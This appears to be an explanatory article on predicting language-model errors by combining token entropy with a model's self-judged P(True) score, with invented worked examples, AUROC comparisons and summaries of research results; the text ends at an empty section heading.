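# Using a language model to judge its own answers, and combining that judgement with token entropy to predict errors

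## Judge scores, token entropy and the errors they should predict

Error prediction for language models means identifying which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong without knowing the right answers. A large language model (LLM) produces false answers as fluently as true ones. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) lists among the remaining limitations of these models that they are often wrong and use very certain language even then. An organisation that puts thousands of questions a day to a model cannot have a person check every reply. If each reply came with a score that tended to be low when the reply was wrong, staff could check only the low-scoring replies.

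Token entropy and self-judge scores need neither a reference answer nor a human grader. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are as it writes. A self-judge score comes from sending the completed answer back to the model that wrote it and asking whether the answer is correct.

### How a language model writes an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens match a word. Words in other languages are split into more pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the text so far, the model's neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add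 up to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this step with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

The program then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, but most systems draw at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The program adds the chosen token to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats this until the model generates a token that marks the end of the answer. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

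Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including any mistakes. If the model has generated a wrong first name, the matching surname may have a probability close to 1. A wrong answer can therefore contain a series of high-probability tokens.

### Token entropy

Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_V at some position in the answer. The token entropy at that position is

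H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V)

Token entropy is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, the unit used in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026), and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

A confident model might assign probabilities of 0.97 to "Darwin" after "Charles" and 0.01 to each of three other names. "Darwin" then contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04 bits, and each of the other names contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.07 bits, for a total of 0.24 bits. The textbook's distribution after "So long and thanks for" is less certain. Its four terms are 0.52, 0.53, 0.41 and 0.29, which add up to 1.75 bits, not far below the 2 bits for four equally likely tokens.

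Entropy also depends on temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the same four logits give "all" a probability of 0.95, and the entropy drops to about 0.3 bits. Entropies are therefore comparable only when computed at the same temperature.

The hesitant example also shows why entropy is an indirect sign of error. All four continuations are acceptable English, so the 1.75 bits of entropy reflect a free choice of wording. Entropy is high both where the model lacks a fact and where several phrasings would work.

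In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy in long chains of reasoning, using more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had one above 0.672. With natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning, 0.672 is roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The high-entropy tokens were mostly words that connect the steps of an argument or change its direction, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because". The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues also point out that the same word can have low entropy in one place and high entropy in another.

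Scoring a whole answer requires combining these values into one. The mean over all tokens is a common choice, and *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) also lists the maximum and the sum. All three measure uncertainty about the next token. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes this from uncertainty about the final answer and gives a case where the two differ. On AIME problems from 2024, the token entropy of two Qwen models fell from step to step at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions.

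### Language models as judges

Developers began asking language models to judge texts to save human labour. A translation or a conversation has no single correct form that a program could check it against, so developers used to ask people for ratings. Jurafsky and Martin describe that work as expensive and tiresome, especially when a team wants to compare many slightly different versions of a system, and they note that using a model also spares people from reading abusive text. The method took hold in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human raters, most of them graduate students, on answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 85% of cases on the first part, while the raters agreed with each other in 81%.

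A judge can compare two answers and name the better one, or it can score a single answer. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while scores for single answers may miss small differences and may shift if the judge model changes. Only the single score is directly useful for predicting errors, because the user has one answer and wants to know whether it is right, and the better of two answers may still be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), on the grading of students' mathematics, also links single-answer scoring to tasks that need an absolute judgement.

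Either kind of judge can work without a reference answer, but having one clearly helps. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had 11 open models rate single answers from 1 to 5 and checked whether the higher-rated answer of each pair was the one people preferred. Agreement averaged 67.8% without a reference and 73.6% with one. Zheng and colleagues found a larger effect in a much smaller test on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out independently beforehand. A model can misgrade a problem even if it is able to solve it. On at least one elementary problem, GPT-4 could find the solution when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it when grading.

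Researchers often use a judge with access to reference answers to label each answer as correct or incorrect, and they test every signal against those labels. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives a model the question, the reference answers and the proposed answer, and asks it to reply "True" or "False", counting partly correct answers as false. A judge whose score is meant to predict errors must work without the reference, because a user who already had the right answer would not need a prediction.

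### The model itself or another model

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use the same prompt for a self-judge, which is the model that wrote the answer, and an outside judge, which is a different model. The judge sees a question and a proposed answer and may reply only that the answer is correct (scored 1), that the answer is incorrect (0), or that the judge is not sure (0.5).

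The self-judge receives a fresh query without the conversation that produced the answer, so it works from the same text as an outside judge would. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of self-evaluation, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models for the probability that their own answers were true. They note that a model in their set-up could not distinguish tokens it had written from tokens someone else supplied. An outside judge is a separate model whose training may have covered facts that the writer's did not, but using one requires access to a second model. A self-judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer, and may also score its own answers too generously, a tendency known as self-preference.

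### Correctness and quality

MT-Bench evaluated judges by their agreement with human preferences, which is different from their success in spotting errors. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests the two separately. On some of its datasets a judge has to reproduce people's preferences between answers, and on others it has to tell whether the final answer is correct. A judge may reproduce preferences well because it recognises clear and thorough writing, but a wrong answer can also be clear and thorough.

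Many judge prompts mix correctness with quality. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. A score of 7 could mean a correct answer in clumsy prose or a polished answer with a mistake in it. A quality score may be the best available measure for a poem or a letter, which has no single right answer. But the prompt should ask only about correctness when the answer is a date, a sum or a diagnosis, because that is all the correctness label records.

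### Measuring how well a score predicts errors

Bouchard and Chauhan treat error prediction as a yes-or-no decision, flagging every answer whose confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. The results depend on the threshold, and a good threshold for one score is no guide to a good threshold for another, so researchers usually compare scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5, and a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gets 1. For entropy, the AUROC is the chance that the correct answer has the lower value, because low entropy means high confidence.

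Here are five invented answers, three correct and two wrong.

| Answer | Correctness label | Mean token entropy (bits) | Self-judge verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.1 | correct |
| B | correct | 0.2 | correct |
| C | correct | 0.6 | correct |
| D | wrong | 0.4 | incorrect |
| E | wrong | 0.8 | correct |

Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Entropy ranks the correct answer higher in five of them and fails only on C and D, because the wrong answer D has lower entropy. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. The self-judge ranks D below all three correct answers, which earns three points, and ties E with all three, which earns half a point each. Its AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A judge that called all five answers correct would tie every pair and score 0.5, even though it was right about A, B and C.

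AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it. As Kadavath and colleagues note, it does not measure calibration, the agreement between a stated probability and the actual share of correct answers.

*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.699 for mean token entropy, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. This means that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower mean entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also one of the two models whose entropy fell similarly in right and wrong solutions. These results are compatible because the AUROC compares average entropy between solutions, while the earlier result tracks how entropy changes within a solution, on a different set of problems. Together they suggest that token entropy is useful for predicting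 errors but misses many of them.

### What the extra call might buy

Bouchard and Chauhan point out that scores like token entropy need only simple arithmetic on probabilities the model has already computed, so they add no delay or generation cost. A self-judge score needs another call to the model, which has to process the question and answer again. Many providers withhold token probabilities, and in those cases the judge score may replace token entropy, which the user can't calculate. Where both are available, the extra call is worthwhile only if it improves error prediction enough to justify the added delay and computation.

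A model's judgement of its own answer may add information to token entropy because it assesses whether the complete answer is true, whereas entropy measures the model's uncertainty about each next token as it writes. The judge could in principle ignore harmless uncertainty about wording and catch a contradiction between the first line and the last. But both signals come from the same model, so they may miss the same errors. If the model learned a false fact in training, it may write that fact with low entropy and then judge it true.

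There are three separate questions about a judge score: whether it predicts errors, whether it predicts them better than entropy, and whether it improves a prediction that already uses entropy. In the table, the self-judge predicts errors better than chance but worse than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.83. But it rejects D, the wrong answer that entropy ranked too high. Ranking the answers by verdict first, and by entropy within each verdict, puts all three correct answers at the top and raises the AUROC to 1. If the judge had instead rejected E and accepted D, its own AUROC would still be 0.75, but the combined AUROC would stay at 0.83, the same as entropy alone, because E already has the highest entropy of the five.

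## How to get a judge score from the model that wrote the answer

The self-judge in the example above could only accept or reject an answer. Much of the research uses a finer score, P(True), which is the probability a model gives the token "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. Either kind of score depends on what the prompt contains, whether the model judges in a new conversation, whether it reasons before its verdict, and how it expresses that verdict.

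### What the prompt contains

Every judge prompt needs the question and the proposed answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions and shows the judge only the option the model picked. That is enough when the answer is a date or a name. But the judge can't check a bare final number in a mathematics problem without solving the problem again, so *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) also includes the written reasoning. The judge can then look for a faulty step, but it can also accept the faulty reasoning and reach the same wrong answer, as GPT-4 did with some of the wrong solutions that Zheng and colleagues showed it.

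A prompt can also list other answers the model gave to the same question, so the judge can compare the proposed answer with them. This requires extra calls because the model has to answer several times.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Phalod compared two prompts that differed only in their opening sentence, which in one prompt presented the task as an audit. Switching prompts changed the AUROC by at most 0.026 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but made a larger difference for one model on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

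### A new conversation or the old one

The developer can ask the model to judge its answer straight away in the same conversation, or in a new one that contains only the question and the answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for a new one. In the old conversation, the model's first output anchors its later judgements, and models trained on human feedback tend to agree with what they are shown. Models also perform worse as their input gets longer, and the new conversation typically gives the model 5,000 tokens or fewer to read. Some of the evidence for this argument comes from other tasks, such as debates between models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that telling a model it had written an answer shifted its scores less, and less consistently, on question answering than in that paper's main tests.

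### Reasoning before the verdict

A model can give its verdict as the first token of its reply or after writing out a check of the answer. Writing out the check lets the model redo a calculation, which sometimes changes the result. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked small open models to choose the better of two answers with a single character, then let them continue writing. Depending on the model, up to 5.5% of the replies that began with a verdict contained arguments for the other answer later on.

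Reasoning first makes the verdict token's probability less useful as a score. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge that had to write its reasoning before choosing one of four verdicts. The reasoning had already reached a conclusion, and the verdict token only repeated it. A probability near 1 then means that "True" follows from this particular piece of reasoning, though another attempt might have ended in "False". A developer can allow for this by sampling several reasoned verdicts and using the share that are "True", which requires several long calls.

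A model can also be asked for its confidence before it answers. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence estimate before it reasons about a question and another after it has answered. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this produced better calibration and a higher AUROC than training it to give only one of the two. Only the second estimate can take account of mistakes in the answer, because the first is a prediction of success made before the answer exists.

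### The form of the verdict

A choice between "True" and "False" matches the correctness label directly. Bouchard and Chauhan's three-way prompt adds "not sure", which lets the model express doubt, but models may choose it too rarely. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. *Cherry-pick Override* describes a similar pattern in judges whose instructions allowed them to call a case "conflicting".

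The judge can also give a number, say from 1 to 5, or fill in a rubric with a separate score for each criterion. A rubric is useful if it scores factual accuracy separately from clarity and style, so that the developer can use the accuracy score alone. Whole-number scores produce many ties. Where token probabilities are available, a common remedy is to multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, the weighted score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1.

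### Computing P(True)

When the prompt ends by asking whether the proposed answer is true or false, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. P(True) can be calculated from these logits without generating any text. "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space often have separate entries in the vocabulary, so Phalod adds up the variants.

Let A be the sum of e raised to the logit of each variant of "True", and B the same sum for "False". Softmax divides both by Z, the sum over the whole vocabulary, so the variants of "True" have a total probability of A/Z and those of "False" have B/Z. P(True) is the share of "True" within these two totals:

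P(True) = (A/Z) / (A/Z + B/Z) = A / (A + B)

Dividing the top and bottom by A gives 1 / (1 + B/A). Since B/A equals e raised to −(ln A − ln B), the formula becomes

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ln A − ln B))

This is the logistic function applied to the difference ln A − ln B. It equals 0.5 when the difference is 0 and approaches 1 as the difference grows in favor of "True".

Here is an invented example with six tokens.

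| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| "True" with a space in front | 5.0 | 148.4 |
| "True" | 4.0 | 54.6 |
| "TRUE" | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| "False" with a space in front | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| "False" | 3.0 | 20.1 |
| "FALSE" | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A is 205.7 and B is 54.2. Their natural logarithms are 5.33 and 3.99, the difference is 1.33, and the logistic function turns this into 0.79. Counting only the plain tokens "True" and "False" would give 54.6 / (54.6 + 20.1), or 0.73, from the same judge. Gulati and Wunder use the same formula with "YES" and "NO".

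Because Z cancels out of the formula, P(True) doesn't show how likely the model was to answer with either label. If the variants of "True" have a total probability of 0.008 and those of "False" 0.002, P(True) is 0.8, even though the model was 99% likely to begin its reply with something else. Villuri and colleagues found that some models often begin with something other than a verdict. On a benchmark of difficult technical questions, the most likely first token of three Qwen3 models was not a verdict for 12% to 49% of the pairs of answers, although the prompt asked for exactly one character. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B began with a verdict from 51% to 68%. When the models did not begin with a verdict, the probabilities of the labels mostly reflected which answer came first.

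Their judges compared pairs of answers, so the percentages may differ for True/False questions about a single answer. Either way, the remedy takes little compute. The program checks whether the most likely first token is a verdict and has the model write a full reply only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the full replies.

Commercial services may return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, a limit that Gulati and Wunder also examine. If no variant of "False" is among the 20, the formula gives exactly 1, so all such answers tie.

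### Why a probability ranks answers more finely

A True/False verdict sorts answers into two groups but doesn't rank the answers within each group. In the earlier five-answer example, the self-judge accepted the wrong answer E along with the correct answers A, B and C, and its AUROC was only 0.75 because E tied with them. Suppose its P(True) was 0.97 for A, 0.92 for B, 0.85 for C, 0.60 for E and 0.10 for D. The verdicts would be the same, because only D is below 0.5, but every correct answer would rank above every wrong one, so the AUROC would be 1.

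P(True) can also rank answers less accurately than the plain verdicts do. If E had a P(True) of 0.95, only A would rank above it, and the AUROC would drop to 4/6, or 0.67.

Ties matter most when staff can review only a fixed number of answers. If they can read 50 of 1,000 answers and the judge rejects 200, the verdicts don't show which 50 of the 200 to read. Gulati and Wunder break such ties at random in their evaluation, and they leave the plain verdict out of their main comparison because it loses most of the ranking information. A developer without access to token probabilities can recover some of that information by asking for the verdict repeatedly and counting the replies. If 15 of 20 replies are "True", the estimated probability of "True" is 0.75. With 20 replies, the estimate can change only in steps of 0.05.

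### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the name P(True) for the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The models answered trivia questions, filled in missing words, did arithmetic, solved school mathematics problems and wrote short programs. A second prompt showed the model the question and the proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the team read the probability the model gave each option.

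For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This gap in accuracy was wider for larger models. Models of every size were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are hard to judge because many lie close to the boundary between what it would call true and what it would call false.

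Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration, with much less effect on AUROC. A developer who only wants to rank answers may therefore need few examples, but they matter more if a score of 0.8 has to mean an 80% chance of being right.

The team then showed the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the five answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model has to say whether James Monroe is right. Seeing the other answers made its judgements clearly better on trivia, missing words and arithmetic, but helped less with programs and written mathematical solutions. This may be because a repeated name is easy to spot, while two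 correct programs can look different.

These results come from models much weaker than today's, and the team used the first prompt it tried. The team also warned that training on human feedback can make calibration worse. In a quick test on one model trained this way, dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three sets of questions.

### Turning sampled answers into a multiple-choice question

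*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) also shows a model several of its own answers, but as competing alternatives. The model first generates the answer to be judged by taking the most likely token at every step. It then randomly samples 2 to 16 more answers. A smaller language model groups the answers that have the same meaning. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group, "Rome" and "It's Rome" form another, and "Berlin" forms a third.

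The original model then receives a multiple-choice question with one option for each group, plus "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability it gives to the letter of the group containing the answer being judged. Unlike the P(True) formula above, this calculation uses the full softmax, so any probability on tokens other than the option letters lowers the score.

Cao and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on 9,960 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 search-engine queries from Natural Questions. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the models. Perplexity is computed from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

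| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped options, 8 extra answers | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 |
| Grouped options, 2 extra answers | 0.915–0.933 | 0.823–0.851 |
| Options without grouping, 8 extra answers | 0.874–0.914 | 0.741–0.787 |
| P(True) | 0.737–0.890 | 0.609–0.799 |
| Perplexity | 0.876–0.895 | 0.706–0.749 |

With eight extra answers, grouped options beat the best rival method by 0.02 to 0.05 for every model on both datasets, and it kept most of that advantage with only two. It also did best on a set of news summaries. Its probabilities were more accurate too. On TriviaQA, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and a correctness label of 1 or 0) was 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.12 to 0.21 for P(True).

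Unless they are grouped, two wordings of the same answer split the probability between them, which makes a correct answer look doubtful. Without grouping, the multiple-choice question did worse than plain P(True) for three of the seven models on Natural Questions. The repeated names in the 2022 prompt could not split the probability this way, because the model still chose between "True" and "False". Reversing the order of the options lowered the AUROC by at most 0.024.

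The score isn't purely a self-judgement, because the number of options can affect the probability of each. That number is also already a sign of uncertainty, since a question with six options means that the model gave five different answers, and the sixth option is "None of the above". GPT-4.1 produced the correctness labels, so they contain whatever mistakes it made. Cao and colleagues compared the methods but did not combine them, so their results don't show how much the option probability would add to token entropy.

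### P(True) and stated confidence

Stated confidence is text the model writes, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". P(True) comes from the probabilities the model assigns to a verdict, which it may never write out. The two can give very different results for the same model. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.812 for the stated confidence of Google's Gemini and 0.507 for its P(True), which is no better than guessing. The AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 across the three models tested.

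*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model answered each question many times and each answer's vote was weighted by a confidence score. P(True) improved the vote most, although it was only moderately calibrated. A yes/no confidence that the model stated in words was the best calibrated but improved the vote least. Findings about one of these scores are therefore weak evidence about the other.

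Good calibration and good ranking don't always occur together. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help find the errors. One of the comparison methods in *CALIBER* came close to this, with confidence that was off by 0.023 on average and an AUROC of 0.508. Phalod reports the reverse for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, where P(True) ranked answers much better than their average token log-probability did but had a higher calibration error (0.24 against 0.17).

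Stated confidence can also be poorly calibrated. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a leading model judged dice whose true bias was known, and its stated confidence did not predict how large its errors were.

### Uncertainty about the verdict

The token entropy defined earlier comes from the tokens of the answer. The verdict has an entropy of its own, which measures how unsure the judge is. If p is P(True), it is

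H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, apply this formula to panels of judges. They turn the log-probabilities of the verdict tokens into probabilities, fit a statistical model to them, and take the entropy of the average prediction.

Verdict entropy is 1 bit when P(True) is 0.5 and 0.29 bits when P(True) is either 0.95 or 0.05, so it doesn't distinguish a firm acceptance from an equally firm rejection. Among accepted answers, ranking by low verdict entropy gives the same order as ranking by high P(True). Among rejected answers it gives the reverse order, so the answers the judge is most sure are wrong would look the safest. P(True) itself is therefore the better score for predicting errors in answers.

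Verdict entropy is instead useful for deciding whether to rely on the judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives a verdict only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still unsure, it passes the case to a person. Ba and colleagues used the entropy of a judge panel's average probability to detect wrong majority verdicts, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.79 across five benchmarks. Entropy misses cases where the judges confidently agree on the wrong verdict.

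High verdict entropy can also come from disagreement among experts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* shows that when a judge predicts how a group of experts would label an item, the entropy of the prediction is the sum of the judge's ignorance and the experts' real disagreement. Experts usually disagree more when scoring the quality of an essay than when marking a question with one agreed answer.

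## How to read uncertainty from token probabilities and hidden states

Unlike P(True), mean token entropy doesn't require a second call to the model. It is one of several scores that a developer can calculate from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. The model's internal activations also contain signals of uncertainty, but only someone who runs the model can read them.

### Features of the token probabilities

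Mean and maximum token entropy are the average and highest entropy across the tokens in an answer. Both depend on the whole probability distribution at each position, including tokens the model did not write.

Sequence probability uses only the tokens the model wrote and multiplies their probabilities. Each factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, and a long answer can look doubtful even if every token in it was likely. Length normalization corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity and the average log-probability are transformations of this mean and rank answers identically, so *Entropy Sentinel* reports the same AUROC for all three in every test. Minimum token probability is the lowest probability of any token in the answer. It is used because one unlikely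 token may be where the answer went wrong.

The top-two margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely token. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) averages this margin over the tokens in the answer.

First-token confidence looks at a single position. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, find the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy H:

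First-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

A hundred equally likely tokens have an entropy of log 100, so the score runs from 0 for complete uncertainty to 1 for complete certainty.

### Two answers, seven scores

Suppose a model is asked who painted two Dutch paintings. For *The Night Watch*, it correctly writes "Rembrandt van Rijn". For *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, it writes "Frans Hals", but the painter was Johannes Vermeer. The probabilities in this example are invented.

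| Token written | Probability | Alternative | Probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 0.95 | Jan | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| van | 0.55 | end of answer | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Rijn | 1.00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Frans | 0.60 | Johannes | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Hals | 1.00 | none | 0 | 0 |

The sequence probability of "Rembrandt van Rijn" is 0.95 × 0.55 × 1.00, or 0.52, and its cube root is 0.81. The sequence probability of "Frans Hals" is 0.60, and its square root is 0.77.

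| Feature | Rembrandt van Rijn (correct) | Frans Hals (wrong) | Answer that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.43 | 0.49 | correct one |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.99 | 0.97 | wrong one |
| Sequence probability | 0.52 | 0.60 | wrong one |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.81 | 0.77 | correct one |
| Minimum token probability | 0.55 | 0.60 | wrong one |
| Mean top-two margin | 0.67 | 0.60 | correct one |
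| First-token confidence | 0.96 | 0.85 | correct one |

The features give conflicting results because of the word "van". The model assigned nearly all its probability to Rembrandt as the painter, but that probability was divided between stopping at "Rembrandt" and continuing with the full name. In the wrong answer, the probability was spread over different painters. Maximum entropy, sequence probability and minimum probability don't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

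### Where token probabilities mislead

Synonyms cause the same problem within a single position. If a model splits its probability between "TV" and "television", each word gets a low probability even though their combined probability is high. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* groups tokens with similar meanings in advance. At each position, it then adds up the probabilities of the token the model wrote, the other tokens in its group, and any tokens that begin the same word. Replacing single-token probabilities with these sums raised the AUROC of sequence probability by 0.01 to 0.06 in all 18 combinations of six models and three question sets. The method adds almost no computation when the model answers, because the groups are already made. But it works one position at a time, so it can't detect when two differently structured sentences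 state the same fact.

Averaging token entropy over a long answer can hide a doubtful step among the word endings and formula fragments that the model writes with near certainty. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with an entropy of 2 bits adds only 0.002 bits to the mean. Summing the values avoids this, but the sum also depends on the answer's length. *Entropy Sentinel* tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the competition problems of the MATH dataset. The average negative log-probability had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, and the sum had 0.91. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so most of its success must come from wrong solutions being longer. The experiment also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so some of the long wrong ones may have been unfinished. A developer who uses the sum should check that it still works among answers of similar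 length.

Token probabilities can't fix the third problem, a false fact learned in training. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia with a probability of 0.98, every feature in the table has the same value as it would for a correct fact learned in training. Gabriel and Wang therefore recommend looking up the answer or asking a person wherever confident errors would do harm.

### Semantic entropy

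Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, separates doubt about a fact from doubt about its wording. The program samples several answers to the same question and, as Cao and colleagues did, uses a smaller model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability, and the score is the entropy of these probabilities.

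Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. Counting exact wordings gives shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an entropy of 1.57 bits. Counting meanings gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy drops to 0.88 bits. The remaining uncertainty is about which city is the capital. If the model repeats the same mistake in every sample, the entropy is still 0.

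The drawback is that, with ten samples, the model has to write eleven answers instead of one, and the smaller model then has to compare them. Gabriel and Wang tested whether this extra computation is necessary for short factual answers. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions. They compared first-token confidence with semantic agreement, a measure closely related to semantic entropy. Semantic agreement is the share of ten samples that mean the same as the answer being scored.

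First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for semantic agreement and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that it did as well as semantic agreement without needing ten extra answers. A logistic regression that used both signals improved on first-token confidence alone by 0.021 on average, with gains ranging from 0.009 to 0.045 (for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA). The second signal added so little because the two were fairly strongly correlated (0.67 on average).

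These results are for answers a few words long, where the first token usually determines which name the model gives. A worked solution may begin with "To" or "First", and the probability of that word doesn't indicate whether the result is correct. Gabriel and Wang also did not test P(True) or sequence probability, so it is unclear whether first-token confidence would outperform them on the same questions.

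### Entropy over a whole solution

For longer answers, the entropies of successive tokens form a trajectory that a single average summarises badly. *Entropy Sentinel* describes this trajectory by its mean, maximum, spread, shape and several percentiles, and adds sums and log-probability features. No single feature was best in every case. For Ministral-3 8B, the summed entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH, compared with 0.77 for the mean, but the mean was marginally better on the elementary problems of GSM8K. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best percentile on MATH was the 10th, which describes the tokens the model was most sure of, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.73 for the mean.

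*Entropy Sentinel* is mainly a method for estimating a model's accuracy on a whole stream of questions. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns ten entropy statistics into a probability that an answer is correct, and the average of these probabilities over a set of questions is the estimated accuracy. When the classifier was trained only on GSM8K and a set of olympiad problems, its estimates for eight other science and mathematics benchmarks were off by 3 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For eight of the nine models tested, the ranking of the benchmarks by estimated accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true ranking. Training instead on two benchmarks of medium difficulty gave larger errors.

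A good estimate for a whole set of answers is weaker evidence that a method can judge single answers, because probabilities can be right on average without ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The additional statistics also contributed little here. The median error across the nine models was 10 points using only the summed entropy, converted to a probability, and 8 points using all ten statistics.

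### Attention-head entropy

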